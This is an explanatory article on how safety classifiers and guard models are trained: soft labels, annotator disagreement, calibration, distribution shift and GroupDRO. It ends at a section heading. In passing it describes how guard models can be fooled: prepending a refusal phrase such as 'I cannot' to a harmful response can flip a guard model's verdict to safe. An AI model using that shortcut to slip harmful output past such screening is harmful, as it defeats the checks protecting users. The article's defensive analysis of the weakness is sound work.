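# Soft labels, bilevel optimisation and GroupDRO for safety classifiers facing unseen harms

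## What does a safety classifier learn, and when is a harm outside its training distribution?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or not, or assigns it to a category of harm such as fraud or malware. Websites use safety classifiers to moderate comments. Companies that run chatbots use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and a classifier used this way is called a guard model. Developers train safety classifiers on examples of known harms. Accuracy can fall when the text differs from those examples, and attackers sometimes write such text on purpose.

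Three training techniques aim to limit that fall. Soft labels preserve disagreement among annotators instead of replacing it with the usual majority vote. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) focuses training on the part of the data where the classifier currently performs worst. Bilevel optimisation uses a small set of trusted examples to learn how to train the classifier, for example how much weight to give each annotator. How much any of these techniques can help depends on what has changed between training and use, and researchers describe those changes imprecisely.

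### From text to verdict

A safety classifier's input may be a comment, a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, or a record of what an AI agent did. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guard models for several of these inputs. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard classify prompts and responses, AgentDoG classifies the trace of an agent's tool calls and their results, and PolicyGuard and DynaGuard check text against a policy. The models' outputs also differ, so the comparison maps every output to "safe" or "unsafe".

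Behind such a verdict there is usually a number. For a text $x$ and a list of $C$ classes, the classifier computes a probability $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the probabilities add up to one. With only two classes a single score is enough, say 0.83 for "toxic". Someone still has to decide what 0.83 leads to, and that is the job of a threshold. The forum software Discourse, for example, has a plugin that sends a draft post to Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier from Google, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a value that the site has set, the plugin asks the user whether they really want to post. (Perspective is itself on the way out: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.)

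A higher threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more toxic ones. No threshold is neutral, because a false alarm and a missed threat are rarely equally harmful. Some guard models add further steps between the score and the final decision. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that predicts the harm category and the jailbreak strategy (the method a prompt uses to get around a chatbot's safety training), then combines these predictions using fixed rules.

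A threshold makes sense only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be toxic. A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a small part of the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets in which training and test data differ in realistic ways, cites earlier work finding that letting a classifier abstain when unsure and hand the case to a human moderator can reduce its accuracy on minority groups. This suggests that the confidence scores are least reliable for those groups.

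### From votes to a training target

A safety classifier learns from labels, and the people who assign them do not always agree. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot for the address of the dark web. The chatbot replies that it can be reached through networks such as Tor, then warns at length about crime and the need for caution. A human annotator marked this reply toxic because it tells the user how to get in, while a language model marked it non-toxic because the tone is cautionary. Without a very precise rulebook, both labels are defensible.

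In that dataset, three humans and three language models voted on every text. If four of the six vote "toxic", the usual procedure records only the majority class, "toxic", as a hard label. A soft label would record the split as a probability distribution, two thirds toxic and one third not.

Training then needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on each example. The standard one is cross-entropy loss:

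$$\ell(x,y) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log f_c(x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the share of the label that belongs to class $c$. With a hard label, one $y_c$ equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the labelled class. If the label is "toxic" and the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so the loss for a confident mistake is more than twenty times the loss for a confident correct answer.

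Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples.

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Training a classifier to minimise average loss gives every example equal weight and assumes that future text will come from the same distribution as the training text. The classifier can learn any feature that lowers this loss, even if the feature is unrelated to harm.

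### A phrase in place of the harm

In Cheng and colleagues' dataset of language model responses, 82% of the non-toxic responses contain "I cannot" and 81% contain "I'm sorry". Chatbots usually use these words when they decline a harmful request, and a refusal is usually harmless. A classifier can therefore label many responses correctly by checking only for these phrases. This is a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the label in the training data without being what makes the label true. A response that opens with "I cannot help with that" can still go on to explain how to do what the user asked.

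How strongly "I cannot" predicts a non-toxic label depends on both the 82% and the share of toxic responses that contain the phrase. If that share were 80%, the phrase would be nearly useless as a clue. If it were 5%, finding the phrase would multiply the odds of "non-toxic" by about sixteen. Cheng and colleagues report that the phrase misled the model but don't give that share.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of these are labelled "unharmful". The rule "a refusal is harmless" therefore makes no mistakes on half of these responses, and nothing in the ERM objective favours a better rule for them. In a second training set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern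 to developers often taking harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. They also found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful response, without changing anything else, could flip a guard model's verdict to "unharmful".

The problem predates guard models. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it in a task where a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used "not" and "never", and models trained on their sentences failed when a negation appeared in a sentence that contradicted nothing.

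### How 95% can hide 50%

Seeing a shortcut of this kind in the test results requires dividing the data into groups, which are predefined subsets such as all toxic comments on one topic. Average accuracy is the share of all test examples the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Imagine a test set of 1,000 responses. The numbers are invented, except that the share of non-toxic responses with "I cannot" is again 82%.

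| Group | Responses | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, with "I cannot" | 700 | 690 | 98.6% |
| Non-toxic, without it | 150 | 138 | 92.0% |
| Toxic, without it | 110 | 102 | 92.7% |
| Toxic, with "I cannot" | 40 | 20 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The classifier is right 95% of the time but does no better than chance on toxic responses that contain a refusal. Although these may well be the cases that matter most for a safety classifier, they make up 4% of the data and so get only 4% of the weight in the average loss that ERM minimises.

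Something similar happens with real comments. One WILDS dataset contains 448,000 comments on online news articles, grouped by the identities they mention (Christian, Black, female and so on) and whether they are toxic. A classifier that Koh and colleagues trained on it with ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% on the test comments but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. They note that classifiers pick up spurious links between toxicity and the mention of certain identities, but that some groups may also be harder to classify because annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention a particular identity. If so, part of the gap comes from the labels, and training that focuses on the worst group will not remove that part.

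"Average accuracy" is calculated differently across papers, so two papers' figures may not be comparable. In some papers, including Cheng and colleagues', it is the mean of the groups' accuracies. For the table above, that gives 83.3%, while the ordinary average gives 95%.

### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use. We can write the data as a mixture of groups, $P = \sum_g q_g P_g$, where $q_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $P_g$ is the distribution of texts in that group. A shift can change the shares $q_g$, the distributions $P_g$, or both, with very different consequences.

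The mildest case, called "subpopulation shift" from here on, is a change in the shares $q_g$ alone. Suppose users discover that refusal phrases get harmful text past the classifier in the table, and toxic responses with "I cannot" grow from 4% of the traffic to 40%, while the other groups keep their relative sizes. Overall accuracy drops from 95% to about 78%, even though the classifier and its accuracy on each group have not changed. Worst-group accuracy, here 50%, is the natural safeguard because overall accuracy cannot fall below it for any mix of these four groups, apart from sampling error.

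That floor no longer holds when the texts inside a group change, that is, when $P_g$ changes. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) separates this within-group shift from a change in group proportions. Suppose the training data contain many requests for a fake passport, all worded plainly. After deployment, users make the same request as a line of dialogue for a film script, or in slang and deliberate misspellings. The topic, the correct label and the assigned group are the same, but the group's accuracy was measured on the plain requests.

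An unseen harm is a whole category that has no examples in the training data but appears after training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests this case using WildGuardMix, which sorts its prompts into 14 risk categories. It removes every example of four randomly chosen risk topics before training, then checks whether the guard model still classifies prompts on those topics as unsafe. The topics are unseen only in the labelled data, since the underlying language model was very likely trained on general text about them. Recognising that a new kind of prompt is unsafe is also easier than recognising that it is new, because a classifier with a fixed list of classes has to divide its probability among them. Cheng and colleagues sort questions into 14 kinds of harm plus "None of the above", so a question about any other harm ends up either in the wrong harm class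 or with the harmless questions.

An unseen harm will not necessarily get a low confidence score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty shows only whether it is unsure which of its training labels applies. The classifier can be entirely confident, and wrong, about text unlike anything in its training data.

Finally, the definition of harm can change while the text stays the same. This is called concept shift, a change in $p(y \mid x)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of slurs and of words such as "queer", which some speakers use to demean a minority and members of that minority have reclaimed. Without knowing who is speaking, even human annotators struggle to say whether a sentence with such a word is toxic, and annotators who hold different definitions will label the same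 sentence differently. When the definition changes, a classifier that reproduces the old labels perfectly is wrong wherever the new labels differ, so it has to be retrained on new labels.

Papers call all four of these "out-of-distribution". Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, under which any difference between two distributions qualifies. They warn that people may believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. Papers on safety classifiers also use the term loosely. Cheng and colleagues use "out-of-distribution risk" for a loss that they measure on validation data from the same distribution as the training data, divided into known groups. *ProGuard* (2025) uses "out-of-distribution" for harms whose categories the experimenters removed from the model's list.

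The term "subpopulation shift" is also ambiguous. Koh and colleagues use it only for groups that all appear in training, as they do here. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use it for subpopulations that the model has never seen, and *Change is Hard* (2023) uses it for both.

Higher worst-group accuracy on known groups is good evidence that the classifier will handle a new mix of those groups. It is weak evidence that the classifier will handle new variants within them, and by itself it is no evidence that the classifier will catch a harm nobody labelled. Conversely, a guard model might flag a topic omitted from its training data quite well and still miss toxic responses that begin with an apology. Results are harder to interpret in real deployments because, as *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) observes, actual shifts are almost always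 an unknown mixture of types. For example, a new kind of scam may bring unfamiliar wording, a surge in one category and a revised policy in the same month.

By default, training treats the annotators' majority vote as the true label and gives every example the same weight in the loss. Both choices are open to challenge, since it isn't obvious how to label examples on which annotators disagree or which errors should count most.

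## What do soft labels change in training?

If two of three annotators call a comment toxic, training on the majority vote pushes the classifier's toxicity score towards 1, while training on the soft label pushes it towards about 0.67. In most experiments that compare the two, soft labels bring the classifier's probabilities closer to the annotators' split. They improve accuracy much less, and the evidence that they help on unfamiliar data comes from experiments on photographs, not text.

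### How the target changes the gradient

Soft cross-entropy is the same cross-entropy loss as before, now with fractional shares $p_c$ in the label and with $q_c$ for the classifier's probabilities:

$$\ell(p,q) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log q_c$$

The classifier reaches $q$ in two steps. It computes a raw score $z_c$, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

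$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Putting the second formula into the first gives $\ell = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \sum_c p_c z_c$, because the shares add up to one. The gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = q_c - p_c$$

or the prediction minus the target. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it.

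Suppose two of three annotators label a comment toxic, and the classifier currently gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9. If the target is the majority vote, the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and training raises the toxicity score. If the target is the soft label, 0.667, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.667 = +0.233, which is more than twice as large and lowers the score.

The soft-label loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, but it isn't zero even then. In the example, the loss is 0.838 at a score of 0.9 and 0.637 at a score of 0.667. The 0.637 is the entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly they are spread, and no classifier can remove it. The other 0.201 of the loss at 0.9 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the classifier's distribution is from the annotators'. Many of the studies below report this divergence. A hard label has zero entropy, so the loss keeps falling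 as the score approaches 1. Training therefore keeps raising scores that are already on the right side of any sensible threshold, which is one way that classifiers become overconfident.

Randomly sampled hard labels can give the same average gradient as soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) studies stochastic label sampling, which draws a new hard label for each example at the start of every pass through the data, with probabilities equal to the vote shares. The comment above would be labelled "toxic" in about two thirds of the passes, with a gradient of −0.1, and "not toxic" in the rest, with a gradient of +0.9, so the average is again +0.233. Individual updates are noisier than with soft labels, especially for examples on which the annotators split evenly.

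### Where the probabilities come from

Vote shares are the simplest source of soft labels, and their quality depends on how many people vote. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, is still a standard test bed for soft labels. Each annotator can also report their own doubt. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people look at handwritten digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. In one version of their soft labels, an "unsure" counts as half a "yes".

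Annotators' votes can have different weights. If the dissenter in the example has half of the total weight and the other two annotators have a quarter each, the target falls from 0.667 to 0.5. Cheng and colleagues learn the weights through bilevel optimisation and use plain vote shares as a baseline.

Another model can also supply the targets. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model trains on the output probabilities of a "teacher". This needs no extra annotators, but the student can inherit the teacher's mistakes. Peterson and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a network has learned the right similarities between classes. Pavlovic and colleagues found that when people relabelled a set of artificial digits whose label probabilities came from a model, the most likely digit changed for about a third of the images, compared with about 3% for real handwriting.

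Label smoothing, finally, makes soft targets out of a single hard label $y$ by spreading a fixed amount of probability $\alpha$ evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$p_c = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[c=y] + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.2$, label smoothing gives every toxic example a target of 0.9, whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one. This discourages extreme scores but adds no information about which comments are contested. Smoothing is therefore a useful control, because if it worked as well as real vote shares, there would be no reason to pay for the extra votes.

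### Recovering one label or keeping the split

When three annotators split two to one on a comment, the dissenter may have misread it, in which case there is a correct label and the task is to recover it. Or all three may have understood the comment but disagreed about what counts as harmful. Picking one label then discards accurate information about how people judge the comment.

Majority voting belongs to the first view and treats every annotator as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene model, a classic refinement, assumes that each example has one hidden true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it right. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says "not toxic", while two who are right 60% of the time say "toxic". The probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the comment is toxic and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it isn't. If both labels were equally likely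 beforehand, the estimated probability of "toxic" is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.2, even though two thirds of the annotators chose it. A training set can use 0.2 as a soft label, but it measures uncertainty about the true label, not the share of people who would choose "toxic".

Snorkel, a system for building training sets without labelling every example by hand, produces soft labels from rules. A developer writes short programs that vote on a text's label or abstain, such as one that votes "toxic" whenever a slur appears. Snorkel estimates each program's accuracy from how the programs agree and disagree, then combines their votes into a probability for each class.

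These estimates can themselves be wrong. Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore train against the worst label distribution $Q$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the estimated one, $\hat P$:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde y}\Big[\sup_{Q:\,d(Q,\hat P)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,\ell(f(x),y)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde y$ stands for the annotators' votes on $x$. A rule derived from this formula assigns a training label only if the most probable class beats the runner-up by a set ratio. With a ratio of 3, an estimate of 0.8 against 0.2 would pass and one of 0.67 against 0.33 would not. Filtering out uncertain examples is sensible if the uncertainty comes from annotators' mistakes, but if it comes from real disagreement, the rule discards the examples that show that disagreement.

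*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much disagreement can be lost when a method infers one true label for each item. Kohli ran one such method, Dawid–Skene, on DICES, two sets of chatbot conversations that large groups of people had rated safe or unsafe. It assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other. It estimated that annotators recognise a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, so it treated "safe" votes as close to random. Kohli judged the results against the raw vote shares, and he acknowledges that this penalises Dawid–Skene for working as designed. Whether losing the disagreement did any harm depends on whether those conversations have one true label.

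In hate speech labelling, some disagreement seems to come from people weighing the same evidence differently rather than from careless reading. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines posts on which annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of all the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading would not easily produce this overlap, although Muhumuza et al. acknowledge that they can't rule out a slip in any particular two-to-one vote.

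Developers can preserve disagreement between annotators by training on vote shares or by modelling each annotator separately. The second approach uses one shared language model with a separate output layer for each annotator. It requires a record of who gave which label, and the developer still has to decide whose predicted judgment counts when the classifier returns a single answer.

### Accuracy changes little

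Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. They compared soft and majority labels on three datasets, training a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model and repeating each comparison with ten random seeds. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets were 3,700 texts rated for politeness and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many ambiguous ones.

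Kohli also used ChaosNLI but retrained the whole language model, with five seeds. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten seeds. Muhumuza and colleagues trained the language model BERT on HateXplain.

| Study | Data | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
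| Singh and colleagues | ChaosNLI (text) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Politeness (text) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Ambiguous CIFAR-10H (images) | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Kohli | ChaosNLI (text) | 100 | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | CIFAR-10H (images) | about 51 | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Muhumuza and colleagues | HateXplain (text) | 3 | 69.1% | 69.1% |

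The one clear gain in the table is Singh and colleagues' 3.5 points on ChaosNLI, where the majority-vote classifier was weak. Kohli's gains were also larger with weaker classifiers. His 0.9-point gain is not statistically significant, but he gained 3.7 points with a different language model that started from 74.7%, and 5.5 points with one that started from 68.4% and had no earlier training on this kind of task. With only 2,179 training pairs, a weak classifier may have more to learn from 100 votes than from one label. A well-trained safety classifier would probably gain less.

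On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that soft labels gave no benefit even on contested posts, where averages over the whole dataset could have hidden one. On posts where annotators disagreed, accuracy was 57.9% with majority labels and 57.7% with soft labels, compared with about 80% for both on unanimous posts. A model with a separate output layer for each annotator did worse on the contested posts, at 54.5%, and got only 24.5% right on those whose majority label was "offensive". Its final answer came from averaging the probabilities predicted for each annotator, which pools the opinions that the separate layers had kept apart. The scoring also limits what any method can show here, because it treats the majority of three votes as the truth on posts where a fourth vote could have produced a tie.

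Some accuracy gains reported for soft labels may come entirely from correcting mistakes in the original labels. Asking several people to relabel a dataset corrects such mistakes, and a classifier trained on the new vote shares benefits from the corrections too. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the effect of soft labels from that of the corrections by training on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On handwritten digits their annotators disagreed on, a small image network scored 69.8% with the new majority labels and 73.7% with the soft ones, so soft labels helped beyond the corrections. Their simplest network scored 58.0% and 58.9% respectively, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Correcting the test labels raised measured accuracy on these digits by about three points, whichever labels the network had trained on.

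### Probabilities move closer to the annotators'

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured soft cross-entropy, which they call soft negative log-likelihood, on test images. Lower is better, and it was 0.728 after training on majority votes, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with stochastic label sampling. Accuracy differed by only about one point across the three. Using the vote shares in the loss or sampling labels from them seems to make little difference, provided the labels are redrawn often. When they kept each sampled label for 50 passes before drawing a new one, the loss rose to 0.669, most of the way back to the majority-vote result.

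Kohli compared soft labels with five strengths of label smoothing to test whether any softening would work as well. The KL divergence from the annotators was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with soft labels, so smoothing gave more than half of the improvement without using any data on how annotators disagreed. But smoothing can't identify the contested examples. Kohli measured this with the entropy correlation, which is high when the classifier spreads its probabilities most widely on the items that divide people most. It was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. The strongest smoothing had a lower divergence than soft labels on the most contested third of the items, but its divergence on the clearest third was more than double that of soft labels.

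These comparisons favour soft-label training because it directly minimises the quantity that the researchers measure. Kohli checked for this by training on labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and testing against labels from the other 20. Soft labels still did better than the best smoothing, with a divergence of 0.171 against 0.212.

Singh and colleagues found lower divergence on all three of their datasets. They report an average reduction of 32% in their abstract, but their figures work out to 13% for ChaosNLI, 16% for politeness and 32% for the photographs, an average of about 20%. When the classifier wrongly labelled HateXplain posts on the border between hate speech and offence, its average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels and 0.65 with soft labels, which is still high for wrong answers.

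Whether soft labels improve calibration depends on how correctness is defined. The usual measure, expected calibration error, compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy against the majority label. Suppose 60% of annotators call each of 100 comments toxic, and the classifier gives every comment a score of 0.6. The scores match the annotators' split exactly, but the majority label is always "toxic", so the classifier counts as badly underconfident. This is why the error in Kohli's main comparison was higher with soft labels (0.098) than with majority labels (0.036). On CIFAR-10H, where people agree about most photographs, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a lower error with soft labels (0.019) than with majority votes (0.070).

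Anyone who switches to soft labels has to reset the threshold for flagging comments, or the classifier may miss contested comments that it used to flag. In the worked example, soft labels lowered the comment's score from 0.9 to 0.67, so a site that flags every comment scoring above 0.8 would no longer flag it.

### Would recalibration do the same job?

If the main benefit of soft labels is better probabilities, temperature scaling may provide it without retraining. It divides all of a trained classifier's logits by one number $T$, chosen on held-out data. With two classes and $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

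*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit this captures. The researchers used 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, with all five agreeing on only 4.1% of the comments. They trained two otherwise identical classifiers, one on majority labels and one on vote shares, and scored them with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted and actual vote shares. The majority-trained classifier started at 0.294. A perfect score of zero is out of reach because five votes are a random sample of opinion, and a simulation put the best achievable score at 0.069.

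Temperature scaling alone lowered the score to 0.182, half the possible improvement, without using any vote shares. A slightly richer adjustment, with 12 parameters fitted to the vote shares, lowered it to 0.144. Training on the vote shares and then applying the same adjustment lowered it to 0.137. The researchers repeated these steps on a dataset of irony and one of abuse directed at chatbots.

| Share of the possible improvement | Temperature scaling | 12-parameter type of adjustment | Soft-label training plus adjustment |
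|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse severity | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Soft-label training adds only three to ten points in the last column, partly because its gain is counted after recalibration's. On the cyberbullying data, soft-label training without recalibration reached a Brier score of 0.155, or 62% of the possible improvement. Whichever method comes first achieves most of the gain. Recalibration takes much less work for a platform that already runs a classifier, and Bisharat and colleagues could fit their adjustment almost as well from a single vote per comment.

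Temperature scaling reduced the divergence far less in Kohli's experiments, from 0.226 to only 0.212. His majority-trained classifier wasn't very overconfident, and the best temperature was about 1.05, which hardly changes the scores. A single temperature also couldn't add information about which items were contested. Recalibration therefore looks like a good first step when a classifier is overconfident, but it doesn't always replace soft labels.

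Soft-label training helped only on mild and moderate comments, but moderators most need to catch severe ones. On the 487 comments that the majority had graded as severe, the recalibrated majority-trained classifier had a better Brier score than the soft-label classifier in six of ten test splits.

### Why three votes are too few

Imagine that two thirds of a large population would call a certain comment toxic. If three people from that population vote, there is a 30% chance that all three say "toxic", a 44% chance of two to one for "toxic", a 22% chance of one to two and a 4% chance that none do. A third of the time the votes look unanimous, and about a quarter of the time the majority is wrong. The standard error of the estimated share is

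$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{3}} \approx 0.27$$

and bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 89 votes. In the worked example, an unlucky draw of three "toxic" votes would turn the soft-label gradient from +0.233 back into −0.1.

Some of this error averages out over a training set. The gradient depends linearly on the vote shares, so it is right on average even when individual estimates are poor, and a classifier that sees many similar comments can learn the typical split. Entropy estimates, however, remain too low on average. Three votes on the imagined comment have an expected entropy of 0.42, against a true value of 0.64, because so many samples look unanimous.

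Kohli found this difference in practice when he trained on random subsets of the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI. Three votes per item gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that all 100 gave, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Ten votes gave 91% and 74%, and twenty gave 94% and 89%. On the DICES safety ratings, three votes gave 90% and 62%. Kohli calls the DICES result exploratory, partly because the majority label was "unsafe" for 83.5% of the conversations. His figures may also overstate how well a few votes work, since he always used the full set of votes to decide when to stop training.

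Too few votes may also help explain why some classifiers trained on soft labels fail to find contested comments. Bisharat and colleagues used their classifier's uncertainty to pick out these comments and scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft-label classifiers beat a simple word-count baseline at this task by only 0.01 to 0.08 on the same scale. Five votes per comment, as in the cyberbullying data, don't reliably show which comments are contested, so they are unreliable both as a training target and as a test.

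There are partial remedies. One is to add a small number of imaginary votes, $\alpha$ for each class, before computing the shares:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{n_c + \alpha}{n + C\alpha}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, three votes out of three give a target of 0.875 instead of 1. On ChaosNLI, this brought the divergence with ten votes almost level with the result for 100, but had no significant effect on the entropy correlation. Stochastic label sampling may help as well. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated five votes per image, it lowered the soft negative log-likelihood from 0.586 to 0.560, although none of their comparisons with few votes remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither remedy can tell a real split from a careless click.

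### Shifted data: evidence from images

The claim that soft labels make classifiers more robust goes back to Peterson and colleagues. They trained eight kinds of image network on CIFAR-10H with either hard labels or human vote shares, then tested them on photographs that differed more and more from the training set. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant set. Cross-entropy fell by 29% on the ordinary images and by 38% on the distant ones. The paper also reports greater resistance to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool the network.

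In the most distant set, the test for "deer" included gazelles and ibex, and the test for "horse" included zebras, so the networks had to put new kinds of animal into one of ten familiar classes. The closest equivalent in moderation is a within-group shift, such as a known type of scam in new wording, rather than a harm that has no class. The two-point gain is also modest, since nearly half of the answers remain wrong. Part of the gain may come from corrected labels, the confound that Pavlovic and colleagues identified. The networks trained on hard labels were also much more confident when wrong, so temperature scaling might have achieved part of the drop in cross-entropy.

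Gheibi and Ghazizadeh separately tested whether their CIFAR-10H networks' uncertainty scores could distinguish familiar images from those in other datasets. On one such dataset, networks trained with stochastic label sampling scored 0.819 and those trained with soft labels scored 0.810, where 0.5 is chance. Both methods use the same annotator vote shares, and the comparison has no majority-vote network, so it doesn't show that keeping annotators' disagreement helps a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs.

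These studies offer no comparable evidence for text, because Singh and colleagues, Kohli, Muhumuza and colleagues and Bisharat and colleagues all tested their text classifiers on held-out examples from the datasets they trained on. There is also no strong reason to expect soft labels to help a classifier detect an unseen harm, because a vote share measures annotators' doubt about a text they have read and doesn't directly constrain the scores for texts unlike it. Soft labels also don't change how much each example counts in the average loss, so a small group still has little influence on it.

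## How does GroupDRO train for the worst group, and what does it guarantee?

GroupDRO raises the weight of whichever groups currently have the highest losses, however small those groups are. It requires a group label for each training example, and it guarantees that the loss on any new mix of those groups can't exceed the loss on the worst of them. But this guarantee applies to the groups' true losses, and a large neural network can do well on every group in training and still fail on one of them in use. On the standard toxic-comment test, GroupDRO clearly beats ordinary training, but so does sampling every group equally often.

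### One step of training

If $L_g(\theta)$ is the classifier's average loss on group $g$, GroupDRO looks for the parameters that make the largest of these losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The obvious way to do this is to find the worst group at every step and train on it alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found an earlier method of that kind unstable in some settings. Their algorithm gives each group a weight $w_g$ and changes the weights gradually. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the problem becomes

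$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is the same problem as before, because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group.

Each step begins by measuring the groups' losses. The algorithm then multiplies every weight by an exponential of the group's loss and rescales the weights so that they add up to one again:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}$$

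Finally it updates the classifier, using the new weights in the loss. The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights react.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and the second 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.31 and 0.69, so the second group counts more than twice as much as the first. If the losses didn't change, another step would give 0.17 and 0.83. In practice, the extra weight should lower the second group's loss, perhaps while raising the first group's. Once the two losses are equal, both weights grow by the same factor, and rescaling returns them to their previous values.

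Sagawa and colleagues analyse a version in which each step draws an example from one randomly chosen group, raises only that group's weight, and then rescales all the weights. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, they prove that the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The bound grows in proportion to the number of groups, so doubling the groups roughly quadruples the steps needed for the same bound. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. In practice, training uses small batches and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

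### What the guarantee covers

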